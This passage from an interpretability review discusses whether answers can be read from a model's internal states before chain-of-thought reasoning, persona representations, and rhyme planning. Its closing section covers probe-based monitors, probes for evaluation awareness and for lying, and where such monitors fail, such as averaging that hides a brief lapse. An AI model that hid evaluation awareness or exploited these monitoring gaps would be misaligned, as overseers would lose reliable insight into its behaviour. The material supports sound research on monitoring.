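Some answers are readable before the model has written any reasoning at all. Zahedi and colleagues, whose edits located the handoff in Gemma-3-4B-it, also asked that model 400 questions and told it to think step by step. They kept the 258 questions it answered correctly and checked whether a lens ranked the answer first at any layer of any token before the reasoning began:

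| Type of question | Correct answers | Logit lens | J-lens | Wrong answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving one fact | 80 | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
| Combining two facts (multi-hop) | 44 | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Several steps in a row (serial) | 73 | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Putting objects in order | 61 | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

For one question, the model had to name the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House. At the question mark, the J-lens ranked "Canberra" first from layer 25 of 34, before the model had written "Australia". For the first three types of question, answers that were readable early typically appeared at layers 24 to 26.

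Searching every layer of every prompt token gives the right answer hundreds of chances to rank first by luck. A plausible wrong answer had the same chances but rarely ranked first for the first three types, so those results are convincing. For ordering puzzles, the wrong answer ranked first more often than the right one, so the model probably works out the order as it writes.

Zahedi and colleagues made no edits in this experiment, so they can't tell whether the model uses the early answer. That answer might guide the reasoning or affect only the final line, or the model might work out the answer again from the steps it writes. They propose swapping the early answer for another and checking whether the reasoning changes or only the conclusion does.

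*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) partly answers this question. On most of its tasks, probes applied before the reasoning predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9. (AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Pushing the model's state along the probe's direction flipped answers much more often than pushing it in unrelated directions, so the direction affects the answer. However, the paper notes that the push might work partly by favouring certain words at the end, without changing an early decision.

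### When the response keeps depending on the prompt

A persona affects a whole response, so it is a better test of continued reading than a one-word answer. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, studied prompts such as "As Warren Buffett, recommend a book", mainly with Gemma-2-2B-IT, which has 26 layers. He ran four versions of each prompt, with the persona, the task, both or neither replaced by a neutral baseline. At a given layer and position, subtracting the baseline state gives the effect of the persona, Δ(X), the effect of the task, Δ(Y), and the effect of both together, Δ(XY). If the two combine additively, then

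Δ(XY) ≈ Δ(X) + Δ(Y)

At layer 14, the two sides had a cosine similarity of 0.87 at the last prompt position and 0.94 at the first response token. Xu then replaced the real state with the baseline plus the two separate effects and measured how much the model's predictions changed over the next ten tokens. At the last prompt position, the median KL divergence was 0.0004 at layer 6, 0.37 at layer 14 and 1.37 at layer 18. The approach also worked in two small Qwen models, again working best in early and middle layers.

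The small early divergence is only weak evidence of additivity, because the persona text was still in the prompt and higher layers could read it again. A second experiment makes this problem clear. Xu wrote longer descriptions of eight personas, such as an engineer or a doctor, and counted how many of 24 responses contained words typical of the persona within 80 tokens:

| Condition | Responses with typical words |
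|---|---|
| Normal prompt with persona | 16 of 24 |
| Additive state at layer 14 | 14 of 24 |
| Persona effect subtracted at layer 14 | 15 of 24 |
| No persona text in the prompt | 1 of 24 |

Subtracting the persona's effect at the last prompt position did no more harm than keeping it in additive form, so the test can't confirm that the additive state preserves the persona. It does show that the persona's influence over the next 80 tokens hardly depends on that one state.

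The reverse experiment supports this. Xu removed the persona text and inserted the state from the full prompt at layer 14 of the last position. The median divergence from the normal persona response fell only from 3.05 to 2.64. The additive state reduced it to 2.84, and inserting such states at several layers reduced it to 2.81 at best. Layer 14 may be too early for the copied state to determine even the first token, since copying usually starts to work for short answers at about two-thirds of the model's depth. But even a perfect copy at the last layer would set only the first token's probabilities, because later tokens couldn't attend to it.

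Xu concludes that the model keeps attending to the persona text as it writes. This is likely, but he did not test it by blocking that attention. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) provides more direct, though preliminary, evidence that models use the stored states of earlier tokens as they write. In a conversation with Qwen 3 32B, the experimenters altered the KV cache only for tokens the assistant had already written, at layers 32 to 47. The visible text stayed the same, but the persona in the next response changed.

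Rhymes show that models can differ in where they keep information. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models write the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in a word such as "fright". In the largest Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models they tested, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. They also replaced the state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples, with the highest rate at layer 33. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it almost never worked, but replacing the state at the last word of the first line did. Those two models evidently go back to that word when they need the rhyme, even though the information is also present at the line break. The test used only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between the models was large.

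### Monitoring a response as it unfolds

A monitor that reads one layer at the last prompt position can at best forecast the rest of the response. The forecast may be good when the model retrieves a known fact, but it can't be reliable for an ordering puzzle that the model solves as it writes, or for a response whose outcome still depends on which token the model samples later. Classifiers that predict whether a model will lie in a one-word answer have an easier task than those that must predict whether it will lie somewhere in a long one.

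The best token position to probe also varies. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tests probes that detect whether a prompt looks like an evaluation. Reading the last prompt token worked in five models, but in Nemotron3-49B the probe was near chance at most layers, so the experimenters also averaged its score over all prompt tokens. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tries to detect awareness that the model doesn't express in words. Its best probe read the position just before the reasoning, but its median AUC was only 0.66. Deeper into the reasoning, the probes fell to near chance on two benchmarks but improved on another.

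Averaging over the response clearly helps when the aim is to judge existing text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) looks for unsupported claims by having a second model read the response and probing that model's states. Averaging over all response tokens gave scores of 0.73 to 0.80, where 0.5 is chance, while using only the second-to-last token gave 0.63 to 0.70. Averaging scored higher at all 28 combinations of layer and model.

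Averaging a probe's scores over a long response can hide a short lapse, but checking every token separately raises more false alarms. If a probe wrongly flags one token in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will flag 39% of harmless 500-token responses. Neighbouring tokens have similar states, so the real rate would probably be lower, but a threshold chosen for one position still needs testing on whole responses.
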